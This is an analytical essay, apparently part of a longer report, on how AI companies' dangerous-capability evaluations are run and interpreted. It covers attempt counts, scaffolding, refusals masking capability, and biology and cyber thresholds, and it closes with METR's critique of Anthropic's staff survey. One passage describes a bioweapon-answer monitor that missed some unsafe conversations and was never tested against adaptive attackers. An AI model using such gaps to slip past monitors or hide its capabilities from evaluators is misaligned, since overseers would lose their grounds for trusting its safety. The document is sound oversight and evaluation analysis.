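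| Model | Meta's prompt, 1 try | Meta's prompt, best of 20 | With tools, 1 try | With tools, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Tools account for most of GPT-4 Turbo's gain. With Meta's prompt, the model scored only 0.20 after twenty tries, all from half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected its score to level off around 0.50 with more tries. With tools, it scored 0.71 in a single try.

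With Meta's prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo also scored only 0.19 and 0.20 over 20 tries. With tools, GPT-4 Turbo solved everything, while GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved. An evaluator using the original set-up would have missed both how capable GPT-4 Turbo was and how much it had improved on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. Meta's prompt included no instruction to look for a security flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a one-sentence instruction to find and exploit one, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score rose from 0.26 to 0.72.

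More effort can also lower a score. On a second set of Meta's tests, which involved crashing programs through memory errors, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.16 in Meta's paper to 0.76. Glazunov and Brand then noticed that many of the programs had an easy, unintended crash. After they removed it, the model scored 0.55. They published both of their scores, even though they had built the tools themselves and the higher score made their work look better.

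Stein-Perlman writes that Meta's model was not dangerous but that Meta's reasoning was "totally wrong". Two points need correcting against the original papers. Project Zero did not retest any Meta model, and the model whose score rose from 5% to 100% was OpenAI's. Bhatt and colleagues ran several companies' models on default settings to demonstrate their tests, not to clear one model for release. They still drew a general conclusion from their scores about what language models couldn't do, and the scores were a poor basis for it.

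Glazunov and Brand were probably right to conclude that models needed substantial progress before they would make a real difference to the daily work of security researchers. The programs in the tests always contain a flaw that the model can reach by typing an input, whereas much of real security research consists of finding the right place to look. Simplified tasks therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is. Weak elicitation has the opposite effect, but the two errors may not cancel out.

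### The same AI research test, scored differently

The other two comparisons use RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that each take a skilled person several hours. In one problem, the model must make a training program run faster without changing its result. A score of 0 matches the poor starting solution that the model receives as an example, and a score of 1 matches a good solution by the problem's author.

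Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (9 May 2025 edition) reports 0.73 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and notes that Google had "recalculated" the result using METR's methodology. The lower figure of about 0.15 comes from Stein-Perlman, who attributes the change to counting several attempts instead of one. The lower figure presumably appeared in an edition between 16 April and 9 May, since the first edition, dated 16 April, had no dangerous-capability results.

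Google's *Gemini 2.5*, a longer report on the same family of models, explains the method. The model gets 32 hours on each problem, split into 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, and the best run counts. Google used the average for one problem where the model can't see its own score, because a user couldn't have picked out the best run either. The high score therefore estimates the best result someone would get from 32 hours of runs, while the low score is closer to what a typical run produces.

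Google kept its conclusion after the correction but changed its stated reason. In May it wrote that the model averaged roughly 10–30% of expert performance, and that the model's "poor median performance" made it unlikely to speed up AI research substantially. The median doesn't show what a user can get by keeping the best of 43 runs. In the longer report, the model's best runs scored between 50% and 125% of the best human solutions. Google still judged that the model probably lacked the capability, but now because it remained below an alert threshold that Google had set above human performance.

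A good argument for setting the threshold that high is that RE-Bench problems are short and need little background knowledge, so AI models should match people on them well before they can do a whole research project. Google had also mentioned an alert threshold in May, so it did not invent one to deal with the longer report's results. But it did not publish the number, so outsiders cannot tell whether the threshold changed.

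Anthropic's case may have a similar explanation. According to Stein-Perlman, the company measured 0.21 for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, informally called Sonnet 3.6, and 0.24 for its successor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. METR had earlier measured 0.51 for the older model on the same problems. The difference between the two testers' scores for the older model was ten times the difference between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were "not directly comparable" to METR's, and Stein-Perlman assumes this was because Anthropic's elicitation was worse.

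The gap could also arise because the two organisations counted attempts differently. Stein-Perlman reports that Anthropic gave its models only one attempt on AI research tasks, whereas METR's method keeps the best of many. Google's score rose almost fivefold after it adopted that method. METR's figure for the Claude model is only about two and a half times Anthropic's, so the scoring rule alone could explain the difference. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that Anthropic tested carelessly. It is better evidence that readers can't interpret the 0.24 figure without knowing how many attempts the model had.

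### What evaluators can change

Tools let a model act on its surroundings instead of only writing text. *Scaffolding* is the software that connects the model to its tools, feeds back the results and prompts it to plan or try again. Both help only a model good enough to use them. Glazunov and Brand found that smaller models struggled to chain tool calls, which would explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo gained so little.

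Tests can also miss capability by stopping a model too early. Evaluators limit its *token budget*, the amount of text it may read and write, or the number of steps or hours it gets. A model that reaches the limit halfway through a working plan scores zero, the same as one that had no workable plan. When Glazunov and Brand doubled the limit from 16 steps to 32, Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on the memory-error tests rose from about 0.6 to 0.76.

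Fine-tuning can teach a model an answer format or a skill it only partly has, but fine-tuning on dangerous subjects is expensive and requires expert help.

Refusals can also make a model seem less capable than it is. A model trained to decline harmful requests may score zero on a weapons question that it could have answered correctly. The developer can avoid this by testing a version without that training, but outsiders who have only the public product cannot. Barnett and Thiergart count access to such versions, and to fine-tuning, among the advantages that could let evaluators find dangerous abilities before attackers do. A developer loses that advantage if it publishes the model's weights or someone steals them.

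To assess the risk of misuse, evaluators only need to get more out of a model than any likely attacker would. Under-elicitation is a more serious problem for harms a model might cause by itself, since it might use abilities that no evaluator managed to bring out.

### One attempt or many

The number of attempts is the simplest of these choices, and its effect is easy to calculate. If a model solves a task with probability p on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance that it succeeds at least once in n tries is

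1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If a model has a 10% chance of solving a task on each try, its chance of solving it at least once in ten tries is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Suppose a developer treats solving half of its test tasks as a warning sign, and its model has a 10% chance per try on every task. The model will score about 10% if evaluators allow one attempt per task and about 65% if they allow ten, so the number of attempts determines whether the result counts as a warning.

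The formula applies to one task at a time, and applying it to an average score gives results that are much too high. GPT-4 Turbo with tools scored 36% on the memory-error tests in a single try. If every task had been equally hard, ten tries would have raised that to 99%. The actual figure was 69%, because some tasks were so hard for the model that more tries barely helped.

Scoring a model on the best of many attempts makes sense if an attacker could also try many times and pick out the best result. Someone writing an exploit can run it on a private copy of the target software until it works, and failures have almost no consequences. An attacker on a live network can't do this if the first failure sets off an alarm. A novice with ten different laboratory protocols from a chatbot may be unable to tell which one is right. The method is useless for multiple-choice questions, because a model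 guessing at random among four options would be right at least once in ten tries 94% of the time.

Anthropic once had another reason for counting ten attempts. According to Stein-Perlman, the company expected that a model that succeeded at a task one time in ten could probably do far better with little work. Light fine-tuning or better scaffolding may be enough, so occasional success matters even for harms where an attacker would get only one chance.

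### Whether developers now test less

The evidence on whether testing effort has fallen is mixed. Stein-Perlman says Anthropic planned ten attempts per task and later reported one. If he is right, the company's standard fell on this point. He agrees with its original reasoning and criticises the change. OpenAI also gave its models one attempt on AI research tasks in 2025, which is a low standard but doesn't by itself show a decline. Press accounts of testing cut from months to days would suggest one, if accurate.

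Google put more effort into its testing, adopting METR's scoring for RE-Bench and creating a new set of cyber tests designed to be more realistic and cover more stages of an attack. In the longer report, it gave Gemini 2.5 Pro 30 to 50 attempts at each of these challenges, compared with 10 to 30 for the other models. The extra attempts make the new model's lead over its predecessors look larger than it was, whereas critics usually complain about errors in the opposite direction. The model solved six of the 12 hardest challenges, up from the four Google reported in May, though a newer version of the model may also have contributed to the increase.

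When Google released a new version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in early May, it repeated only some of the cyber tests and otherwise relied on its results for the March version. Google justified this by saying that its alert thresholds are well below the level of real danger, so a model that hasn't reached one should still be safe a few months later. This is sensible if the March tests were strong, but if they missed much of the model's capability, some of the safety margin was already gone before the update.

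A developer's tests can also miss more capability over time even if it puts the same effort into them. Over 20 tries, tools barely improved GPT-3.5 Turbo's score but raised GPT-4 Turbo's fivefold, so an evaluation team that kept Meta's set-up for both would have missed far more of the newer model's capability. Google acknowledged in a footnote to its May card that an older model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, now did significantly better on cyber tests than the company had originally reported, probably because of further training and better scaffolding. Any conclusion based on the original scores was out of date by then, even though Google had not lowered its standards.

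The lag may shrink. Barnett and Thiergart think future models could need less scaffolding because developers may train them to work independently from the start, but they call this prediction very uncertain.

### Bias, cost and haste

Weak testing makes a developer more likely to conclude that its model is incapable of serious harm, whether the testing is weak because of motivated reasoning, a tight budget or an early deadline. The fact that a developer underestimated its model therefore doesn't show which of these was the cause.

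Cost explains some of these choices better than others. For its RE-Bench results, Google ran the model on each of five problems 64 times for up to 45 minutes and 24 times for up to two hours. That is up to 480 hours of work by the model, compared with less than four hours for one 45-minute attempt at each problem. It probably still cost very little compared with training such a model. Cost is therefore a poor excuse for counting only one attempt, though a lack of time before a launch might be a valid one. Cost is a better excuse for skipping fine-tuning on dangerous material.

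Some testing is weak because developers are cautious. Google left out two of the seven RE-Bench problems and five of its cyber challenges because they required internet access, which it does not allow during these tests for security reasons. An attacker's copy of the model would not be restricted in this way.

It is more informative to compare tests that a developer wants its model to pass with tests that it wants the model to fail, because a biased developer would put more effort into the first kind. Google's April card has one example. Google had the model produce several solutions and choose among them for SWE-bench Verified, a coding test that companies use in their advertising, while by Stein-Perlman's account its first RE-Bench score allowed a single attempt. But Google also counted single attempts on most of the other benchmarks it advertised, and it gave the model up to 50 tries at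 its most realistic cyber tests, where success was unwelcome. These choices do not consistently favour low scores on dangerous tasks.

Google's correction of its RE-Bench score is also evidence against biased testing, because the company replaced a reassuring score with a worrying one in its own published card. However, it still concluded that the model lacked the capability, so the correction did not require it to add safeguards.

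## Published conclusions that outside readers dispute

A developer that publishes a model's test scores still has to explain why they show that the model lacks a dangerous capability. In *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman's main complaint was that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic mostly left out this explanation and declared their models safe, even though the scores often looked strong. He also criticised weak testing.

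A conclusion can be right even if the published argument for it is bad. The three conclusions examined here are about whether a model can help people make biological weapons, and each needs separate judgements of whether the argument supports it and whether it is true of the model.

### OpenAI's o3

OpenAI's system card for o3 (2025) reports four biology tests. The model beat the average human score of 40% on 350 multiple-choice questions about virology experiments. On questions about knowledge that people usually gain only by working in the field, it beat the 80th-percentile score for scientists with doctorates (63%) but not the experts' consensus score (80%). It mostly scored below the median expert (42%) on 108 open-ended questions about fixing faulty laboratory protocols. OpenAI gave no human score for the fourth test, which covered the stages of making a biological weapon, but noted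 that the test was "reaching saturation".

Stein-Perlman wrote that OpenAI's models matched or substantially outperformed experts on every test except the one near saturation. This is wrong for the protocol questions, where the only version of o3 that beat the median expert could browse the web and had not been trained to refuse dangerous requests. Even that version scored below the experts' consensus score of 54%.

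OpenAI concluded that o3 was below its High threshold, though "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. It did not say what score would have put the model over the threshold, so readers cannot tell how the scores led to that conclusion. OpenAI had also used "on the cusp" in February for Deep Research, which was released about two months before o3.

OpenAI's published reasoning was mostly about experts. It wrote that o3 could help them plan how to reproduce a known threat, but that this added little risk because they already knew so much. A reader could build a better argument about novices from the protocol questions, though OpenAI did not make it. OpenAI considered the open-ended format harder and more realistic than multiple choice, and a novice needs a model that can produce the right answer, not just recognise it in a list.

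OpenAI's argument on cyberattacks was stronger. Stein-Perlman objected that the company never specified what score on professional-level hacking exercises would count as dangerous, and o3 solved 59% of them when given 12 attempts at each. But OpenAI also had o3 attack two simulated networks, and o3 failed to break into either without partial solution code. These failures are easier to interpret because the tasks resemble the feared harm much more closely than a quiz does, and OpenAI had no equivalent test in biology.

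OpenAI rated o3 below High but still released it with a monitor that could block answers about biological and chemical weapons. In a simulation on 309 unsafe conversations collected by testers, the monitor missed four. OpenAI acknowledged that the simulation did not cover attackers who change tactics after a block. Because of the rating, OpenAI's framework did not require a formal report on whether such safeguards were sufficient.

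### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google reported Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on six multiple-choice tests in biology and chemistry without human scores for comparison. A later comparison by Reed and colleagues put the model roughly at or above expert level on all six. Google concluded that the model lacked the dangerous capability because it did not "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottleneck stages of making a weapon. Stein-Perlman wrote in an earlier post, *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals*, that this judgement seemed to rest on open-ended testing for which Google gave no details.

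Google's argument works only if partial or unreliable help is not dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that making a weapon takes five stages and a novice has a 30% chance of completing each. The chance of completing all five is 0.3⁵, or about 0.24%. If a model raises the chance to 90% at two stages and doesn't help with the other three, the total becomes 0.3³ × 0.9², or about 2.2%, which is nine times as high.

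The same numbers also support Google's case. The novice still fails about 98% of the time, and if one of the unassisted stages were nearly impossible, help with other stages would hardly matter. Which interpretation is closer to the truth depends on how hard the unassisted stages are, which Google did not explain in its statement. Google also did not specify whether it thought the model was weaker than a human expert or thought that even an expert-level model would be safe.

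Google was more forthcoming about cyberattacks, disclosing that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early-warning threshold and that a revised version might reach the dangerous level within months. In the earlier post, Stein-Perlman argued that the model might already have reached that level if given better tools. In June he accepted that the reported scores were low enough to suggest it lacked the capability, but he still objected that Google had not specified what evidence would change its conclusion.

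### Claude Sonnet 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 in May 2025. It applied ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution but concluded that Sonnet 4 did not need them. It published the biology results for both models in one system card.

| Test | Anthropic's threshold | Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons-planning trial | Up to 2.8× is acceptable; 5× or more is a significant added risk | 1.70× | 2.53× |
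| Long virology task 1 | Below 50% rules the capability out; above 80% indicates it | 55% | 83% |
| Long virology task 2 | The same | 63.5% | 72% |
| Bioweapons knowledge | As good as experts or better on 27 of 33 questions | 17 | 17 |
| LAB-Bench, four parts | Human level on all four | Nearing human level | Human level on three |

In the planning trial, groups of eight to ten people spent up to two days writing a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Deloitte, a consultancy, graded the plans against a rubric. People with only the internet averaged 25%. Those who also had Sonnet 4, without its safeguards, averaged 42%, and those with Opus 4 averaged 63%.

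Sonnet 4's score on the virology tasks fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's rule called for additional evaluation. Anthropic wrote that the model remained below the 80% threshold, but that threshold is meant to identify dangerous models, so a score below it does not show that a model is safe.

Anthropic had other evidence. Biosecurity specialists at Deloitte questioned both models for three days and found Sonnet 4 about as capable as its predecessor, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and clearly weaker than Opus 4. The two Sonnet models also had similar results in the planning trial, 1.70× for Sonnet 4 and 1.53× for its predecessor. But the people in the trial used an earlier and probably weaker version of Sonnet 4, and the groups were very small. The published margins are 13 points either way for the internet group and 11 for the Sonnet 4 group. Dividing the extremes of the two groups' scores gives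 a crude range of 0.8× to 4.4×, which extends well past the acceptable limit.

Stein-Perlman pointed out that being weaker than Opus 4 does not make Sonnet 4 safe. Anthropic had not been able to clear Opus 4, so the comparison shows only that Sonnet 4 is less worrying than a model that might be over the threshold. The comparison with Claude 3.7 Sonnet is better, because Anthropic had already judged that model to be below the threshold. But if a developer clears each model for being only slightly more capable than the last, it can eventually clear one that is over the threshold. Anthropic recognised this "frog-boiling effect" in another biology test in the same card, so it did not treat that test as strong evidence.

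Anthropic has since used a form of the comparison that does support its conclusion. The company reports on its *Transparency Hub* that Claude Sonnet 5.5 is weaker than Claude Opus 5.5 on most tests, and that Opus 5.5 does not itself reach the higher thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

Stein-Perlman also called two of the thresholds for the Claude 4 models "absurd". In the planning trial, people without Claude scored 25%, so even a perfect score with Claude would have been a 4× improvement, below the 5× threshold. On the knowledge questions, a model as good as the experts would probably beat them on about half. Both Claude models beat them on 17 of 33, so they were roughly at expert level but still ten questions short of the threshold.

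A commenter on Stein-Perlman's post argued that high thresholds are probably necessary because the tests do not require a long memory or learning on the job, which may account for much of the gap between test scores and practical usefulness. Anthropic similarly described planning trials as much weaker evidence than real attempts, which also require materials, persistence and practical skill.

At 2.53×, Opus 4 was within the range that Anthropic called acceptable, but the company considered the result too close to the 2.8× limit to rule out the need for ASL-3. A developer determined to keep concluding that its model was incapable of serious harm could have cited that limit and stopped there. However, because the published thresholds did not determine the outcome, outsiders could not have used them to predict it.

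### When a test stops counting

Anthropic's cards from 2025 contain two changes of standard that look like the kind motivated reasoning predicts, and a third that might be one.

One disputed conclusion concerns Anthropic's results on LAB-Bench. Stein-Perlman quotes Anthropic's statement in the Claude 3.7 Sonnet system card that its version of the test was saturated and no longer valid for ruling a capability out. Three months later, Anthropic reported results on the test for the Claude 4 models without mentioning saturation. It set the threshold at human-level scores on all four parts, and Opus 4 fell short because it was still poor at interpreting figures. Leaving out the saturation made the results look more reassuring than Anthropic's earlier view allowed. But the omission probably changed little, since Anthropic did not rule the capability out for Opus 4 anyway and had other evidence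 on Sonnet 4.

The other clear change came in a programming test in which a model has to remove near-duplicate lines from a file. Anthropic used it to help rule out the ability to do software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The threshold was success in 20% of attempts. Opus 4 succeeded in 33% and Sonnet 4 in 28%, and Anthropic then declared the test "saturated and no longer valid as a rule-out evaluation". Anthropic may have been right to discard the test, but it had treated the results as evidence only while models failed.

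Anthropic's remaining evidence on this point included 42 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified. Anthropic had once planned to count a problem as solved if the model succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. It instead averaged the number solved across ten runs and set the threshold at more than half the problems, or at least 22. Opus 4 averaged 16.6, well below the threshold. That average means Opus 4 solved at least 17 problems at least once, so under the older rule it would have needed at most five more to reach the threshold. Anthropic reported the average but not the number of problems solved at least once, so readers cannot tell whether Opus 4 would have reached the threshold under that rule.

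There is a good argument for using the average. OpenAI also scores single attempts on SWE-bench, because a working engineer doesn't have the hidden tests that reveal which of several solutions is correct. Anthropic similarly used the average on one set of biology questions because an attacker could not have identified the best answers. Sonnet 4 averaged 0.37 on those questions, but scored 0.74 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each. On the long virology tasks, though, Anthropic counted the best of five attempts, which raised the scores on some of its most worrying tests. These choices look more like judgements about realism than a habit of choosing the lower number. But this does not address Anthropic's original reason for counting ten attempts, which was that occasional success can often be made reliable.

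### Rules that changed close to a release

A developer can also change the threshold, or the safeguards it requires, before it has to apply them. Two such changes in spring 2025 happened close to a model release.

OpenAI released o3 in the same week as its new Preparedness Framework, and o3 was the first model it judged under the new rules. The new framework doesn't appear to be the reason o3 stayed below the biology threshold, though the timing invites suspicion. OpenAI described the threshold in the same terms for o3 as for Deep Research, which it judged under the old framework, and placed both models just below it.

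*AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an August 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, says that Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard just before the company had to meet it. The new wording excluded employees who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. The post objects that this exclusion probably covers many people, and that an outside hacker who takes over one of their accounts gets the same access. It offers no direct evidence for its presumption that Anthropic made the change because it could not meet the old standard.

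If the presumption is right, commercial pressure affected what a concession required, but not whether Anthropic made one. In the decision model, narrowing the standard lowers C, which makes a developer more willing to concede. The public then gets an honest rating but weaker protection. Narrowing the standard may have become a common way to relieve the pressure. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found that the largest AI companies had weakened key safety commitments as their models became more powerful.

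### A laboratory trial of the disputed models

The companies' best defence is that a high score on a biology test doesn't mean a model can help a novice in a laboratory. In mid-2025 there was little evidence either way. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) finds that only Anthropic, of the seven developers listed, had run a trial measuring how much a model helps people, and participants in that trial wrote plans rather than do laboratory work.

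Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested the question in a laboratory in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work with the internet alone or with the internet and AI models. The models included o3, the Gemini 2.5 series, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, all without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, such as growing cells and assembling DNA. They used a harmless stand-in, and nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

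The main measure was whether participants completed the three central tasks. Four of 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%) and at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

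Participants often couldn't get accurate answers from the models or recognise wrong ones. When participants had to choose DNA fragments, the models frequently suggested incorrect sequences. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. An expert taking a written test knows enough to catch such mistakes, which is one reason a model's test scores can overstate its value to a novice.

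The trial is less reassuring than its headline result, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from 6.6% to about 12%. Suppose someone thought it equally likely beforehand that AI doubled the odds or made no difference. A non-significant result would lower their estimate of a doubling only to

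0.5 × 0.64 / (0.5 × 0.64 + 0.5 × 0.95) ≈ 40%.

The trial had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, and the same calculation gives about 22% for an effect of that size. The trial is therefore decent evidence against very large effects but weak evidence against moderate ones.

Participants also got only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access never uploaded an image to a model. A determined attacker might get much more help. But the trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that would welcome a reassuring result, was one of the funders. It had a seat on the advisory board but no authority over the design, and the researchers registered their main measure before the trial began.

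### Whom hindsight favours

The critics have the better case about OpenAI's reasoning on o3. OpenAI predicted in April 2025 that its models would soon cross the High threshold, and in July it rated ChatGPT agent High on similar scores, so it needed a better argument for rating o3 below High. The laboratory trial slightly favours OpenAI's conclusion about o3 itself, since o3 was among the models that produced no significant improvement. The July rating was precautionary, so it doesn't prove that either model could give a novice meaningful help.

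Google's conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro has held up better than its critics might have expected. By August 2025, Google was one of four companies warning that their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities, according to *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. But the trial's results were close to what Google had described in its model card: people got further through the intermediate steps but finished no more often. Participants could switch between companies' models, so the result can't be credited to Gemini alone. It also doesn't repair Google's published argument, because Google didn't have these data or, as far as readers could tell, anything like them.

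The trial weakly supports Anthropic's conclusion about Sonnet 4. If people with access to both Claude models and their rivals gained so little, Sonnet 4 alone probably did not help novices a great deal. But the trial did not compare the two Claude models, so it cannot show whether Anthropic was right to treat them differently. If anything, it raises the possibility that the company was too cautious about Opus 4. An unnecessary concession there would be an expensive mistake, and motivated reasoning would lead a company to err the other way, but the trial is too small to establish that the concession was unnecessary.

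## Staff judgement after the tests saturate

When a developer concludes that its model lacks a dangerous capability, critics usually have to judge that conclusion from what the developer chose to publish. In spring 2026, the testing organisation METR reviewed Anthropic's conclusion that Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, could not automate AI research. Anthropic also gave METR unpublished material, including the questions from an internal staff survey and summaries of follow-up conversations with people who had answered it.

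Anthropic then had two thresholds for automated AI research. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. It would reach the higher one, AI R&D-5, if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Anthropic feared that progress that fast could make its existing ways of assessing and reducing risk unworkable.

### When the tests ran out

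Automated tests had been enough to rule out AI R&D-4 for earlier models, but Opus 4.6 saturated most of them, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model. In one test, a model has to make low-level code run faster. Anthropic estimated that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster, and Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold. The model also scored 0.61 on a set of scaled-down research projects, where Anthropic had said that only a score below 0.6 would rule out AI R&D-4.

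Opus 4.6 still fell short on a few tests. When it had to write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, it passed 66% of the complex cases, below the 90% threshold. Anthropic wrote that these tests were no longer useful for ruling the capability out and that it would stop using them, although it could have based its case on such failures.

A model can do well on tasks that last a few hours and still be unable to do a job that lasts months. Anthropic therefore asked 16 members of its technical staff whether, within three months and with better scaffolding and tools, Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher. It reported that none thought so, and it based its conclusion primarily on that result. It called the case for that conclusion "more tenuous than for any previous model" and placed Opus 4.6 in a "gray zone" where the distance to the threshold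 was unclear.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), dated the same month, was worded more confidently. It rated the risk from automated research "very low" and called Opus 4.6 "far from" able to fully automate the work that research in key fields requires. The two descriptions could both be true, because automating a whole field is harder than replacing one junior researcher. But the survey asked only about replacing a junior researcher, and if nobody knows how far the model is from doing that, the survey can't show that it is far from automating a field.

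### How the survey could tilt the result

In May 2026, METR published two versions of its review of the Risk Report's section on automated research. The first covers the report as Anthropic had released it, and METR (2026) recommends that version to readers. The second, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), assumes corrections that Anthropic planned to make. It lists most of the same problems and grades each by severity.

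METR graded the coarse answer options as a significant problem. The lowest option on the key question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who saw a 40% chance that Opus 4.6 could soon replace a junior colleague had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it impossible. Even if all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, Anthropic could have reported that none of them expected it, though a 40% chance cannot support a rating of "very low". METR recommended adding an option such as "less than 1%" or letting people write in any percentage.

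The first answers were also less reassuring than the headline. Eleven people said replacement was unlikely, three said it was likely with three months of improvements, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted the five who had not said "unlikely". It explained that several had given other answers that seemed inconsistent, such as doubting that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. It reported that all five had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or become more pessimistic on reflection.

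Rechecking only the unwelcome answers can bias a count even if every conversation is fair. Suppose one person in five on each side had misread the question. Rechecking all 16 answers would move about one person from yes to no and about two from no to yes, raising the number of yes answers from five to about six. Rechecking only the five yes answers would lower it to four.

An employee can also feel pressure in a conversation that a form does not create, because they may sense which answer a colleague wants. METR graded this as a minor issue. It had no reason to think the follow-ups had put strong pressure on anyone, though it had seen only summaries of them.

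One of the five never directly answered the question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different" but still reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR wrote that an accurate summary would be that one participant gave no direct answer and the other 15 put the chance below 50% after follow-up. In its review of the original report, METR graded this as a significant problem with how Anthropic had presented the evidence. The error made the result look more reassuring than it was, although one answer in 16 hardly changes the overall result.

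The survey's wording also signalled which answer Anthropic expected. Anthropic titled it "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey" and told staff at the top of the survey that it would be a main input on ruling ASL-4 out or in. In the table with the key question, Anthropic asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Staff also knew that their answers could affect which safeguards the company would need. METR found it plausible that this made staff somewhat more likely to understate the model's capabilities, and graded the issue as minor.

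Sixteen people are also few. Even if they had been a random sample of the technical staff and had all said no without prompting, the share of the whole staff who would have said yes could, at the usual 95% confidence level, have been as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/16) ≈ 17%.

METR also rated the sample size a minor issue. It worried more that people misjudge AI's effect on their own work, a concern based on its earlier trials with software developers. It particularly doubted that staff could estimate how much a model they had barely used might achieve with better tools. Such errors could go in either direction, so they make the survey less informative but not necessarily more favourable to Anthropic.

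### METR's verdict

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model automating research in any field was very low, but it wrote of Anthropic's report, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." METR relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had substantially automated any field where that would be dangerous. Anthropic's private evidence, which included examples of the model's mistakes, also supported this conclusion but was not enough without outside evidence. If METR had seen only the evidence in the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the "very low" rating.

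Anthropic released the model before those months of public use, so METR's agreement is good evidence that Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6 but poor evidence that it had sufficient grounds in February. Anthropic did have better evidence than opinions at the time. It reported that Opus 4.6 had failed a significant number of real research tasks that an entry-level researcher would have found straightforward. These failures matter a lot because, to replace such a researcher, a model would have to do nearly all of the job, but Anthropic did not publish how many there were.

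METR also objected to the argument's logic, recording itself as "uncertain" about whether ruling out full automation is enough to call the risk low. METR reasoned that AI could do all the engineering, run all the experiments and analyse the results while people still chose the direction of the research. That would fall short of full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously and bring about the danger Anthropic describes.

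Anthropic planned to make clear that one person had never directly answered, and to add the word "modest" to its description of the scaffolding improvements that the survey had asked about. METR expected these corrections, so it dropped two criticisms from its second version. It kept the rest, including its view that the evidence was inadequate.

Anthropic had the right to redact sensitive information from METR's review and to veto publication of the whole review. It redacted nothing and allowed METR to publish an unfavourable verdict. METR could also say publicly throughout that it was reviewing the report, which weakened the veto because outsiders would have noticed if no review had appeared. METR wants to limit such rights to redactions in future.

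METR's review ran from 6 March to 8 May. By then Anthropic had written a system card for a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover.

### How Anthropic cleared the previous model

Anthropic had first used a staff survey for this purpose three months earlier, and its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 describes an exercise that was more careful in some respects.

| | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 |
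|---|---|---|
| Who answered | 18 staff, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 16 staff, including people in infrastructure and maintenance |
| Time spent testing the model for the survey | More than two hours each | Not stated |
| Rule set beforehand | Fewer than half say the model can replace a junior researcher, and the median productivity boost is below 3× | None |
| Answers | None said it could | Five of 16 first said it could, now or within three months |
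| Median reported productivity gain | 100% | 100% |
| Score on research projects (rule-out below 0.6) | 0.604 | 0.612 |
| Role of the survey | Supported the tests and general impressions | Main evidence |

Anthropic probably didn't drop the rule to save its conclusion, though the timing looks suspicious because it did so just as the survey became its main evidence. Opus 4.6 would have passed the old rule comfortably. Only five of 16 respondents (31%) answered yes, which is fewer than half, and a productivity gain of 100% is a boost of 2×. Anthropic could therefore have kept its conclusion without contacting any of the five. This comparison is rough because the questions were not identical. The old rule was also very lax, since it would have cleared a model that 49% of the respondents thought could replace a junior researcher.

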